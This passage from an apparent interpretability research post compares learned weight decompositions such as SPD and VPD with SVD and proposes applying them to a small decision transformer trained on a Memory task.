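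Learned decompositions take an ordinary network's nonlinearities into account without requiring a special architecture, which is an advantage over both SVD and the eigenvectors of bilinear layers. SVD reproduces the weights exactly but doesn't indicate which terms can be left out for a given input. VPD is trained directly to identify those terms, but the adversarial results show how far it still falls short.

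### Prospects for decision transformers

Nobody appears to have applied APD, SPD, VPD or sparse weight factorisation to a decision transformer or any other trained policy. MemoryDT would be small enough for SPD or VPD. The decomposition would use recorded episodes instead of text, and its losses would compare probabilities for seven actions instead of about 50,000 tokens. The importance networks would need to take earlier tokens as input, as in Christensen and Smith's version, because the first object the agent saw matters most when the agent has to turn.

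The Memory task has only four layouts, so training only on successful episodes would leave many subcomponents free to form new circuits, as with the two sentences about athletes. Including the recorded episodes with mistakes and a range of requested returns would help.

Bloom and Bailey's uninterpreted second component would make a good test case. Part of it could be explained by PCA mixing two vectors, p and q, that represent keys at two positions and are 60 degrees apart. If a head responds the same way to both keys, a single subcomponent that reads along p + q would be enough. If it responds differently, a learned decomposition could return two subcomponents, one that reads p but not q and one that reads q but not p. Their reading directions would be 120 degrees apart, and SVD could not return such a pair because its directions are always perpendicular.
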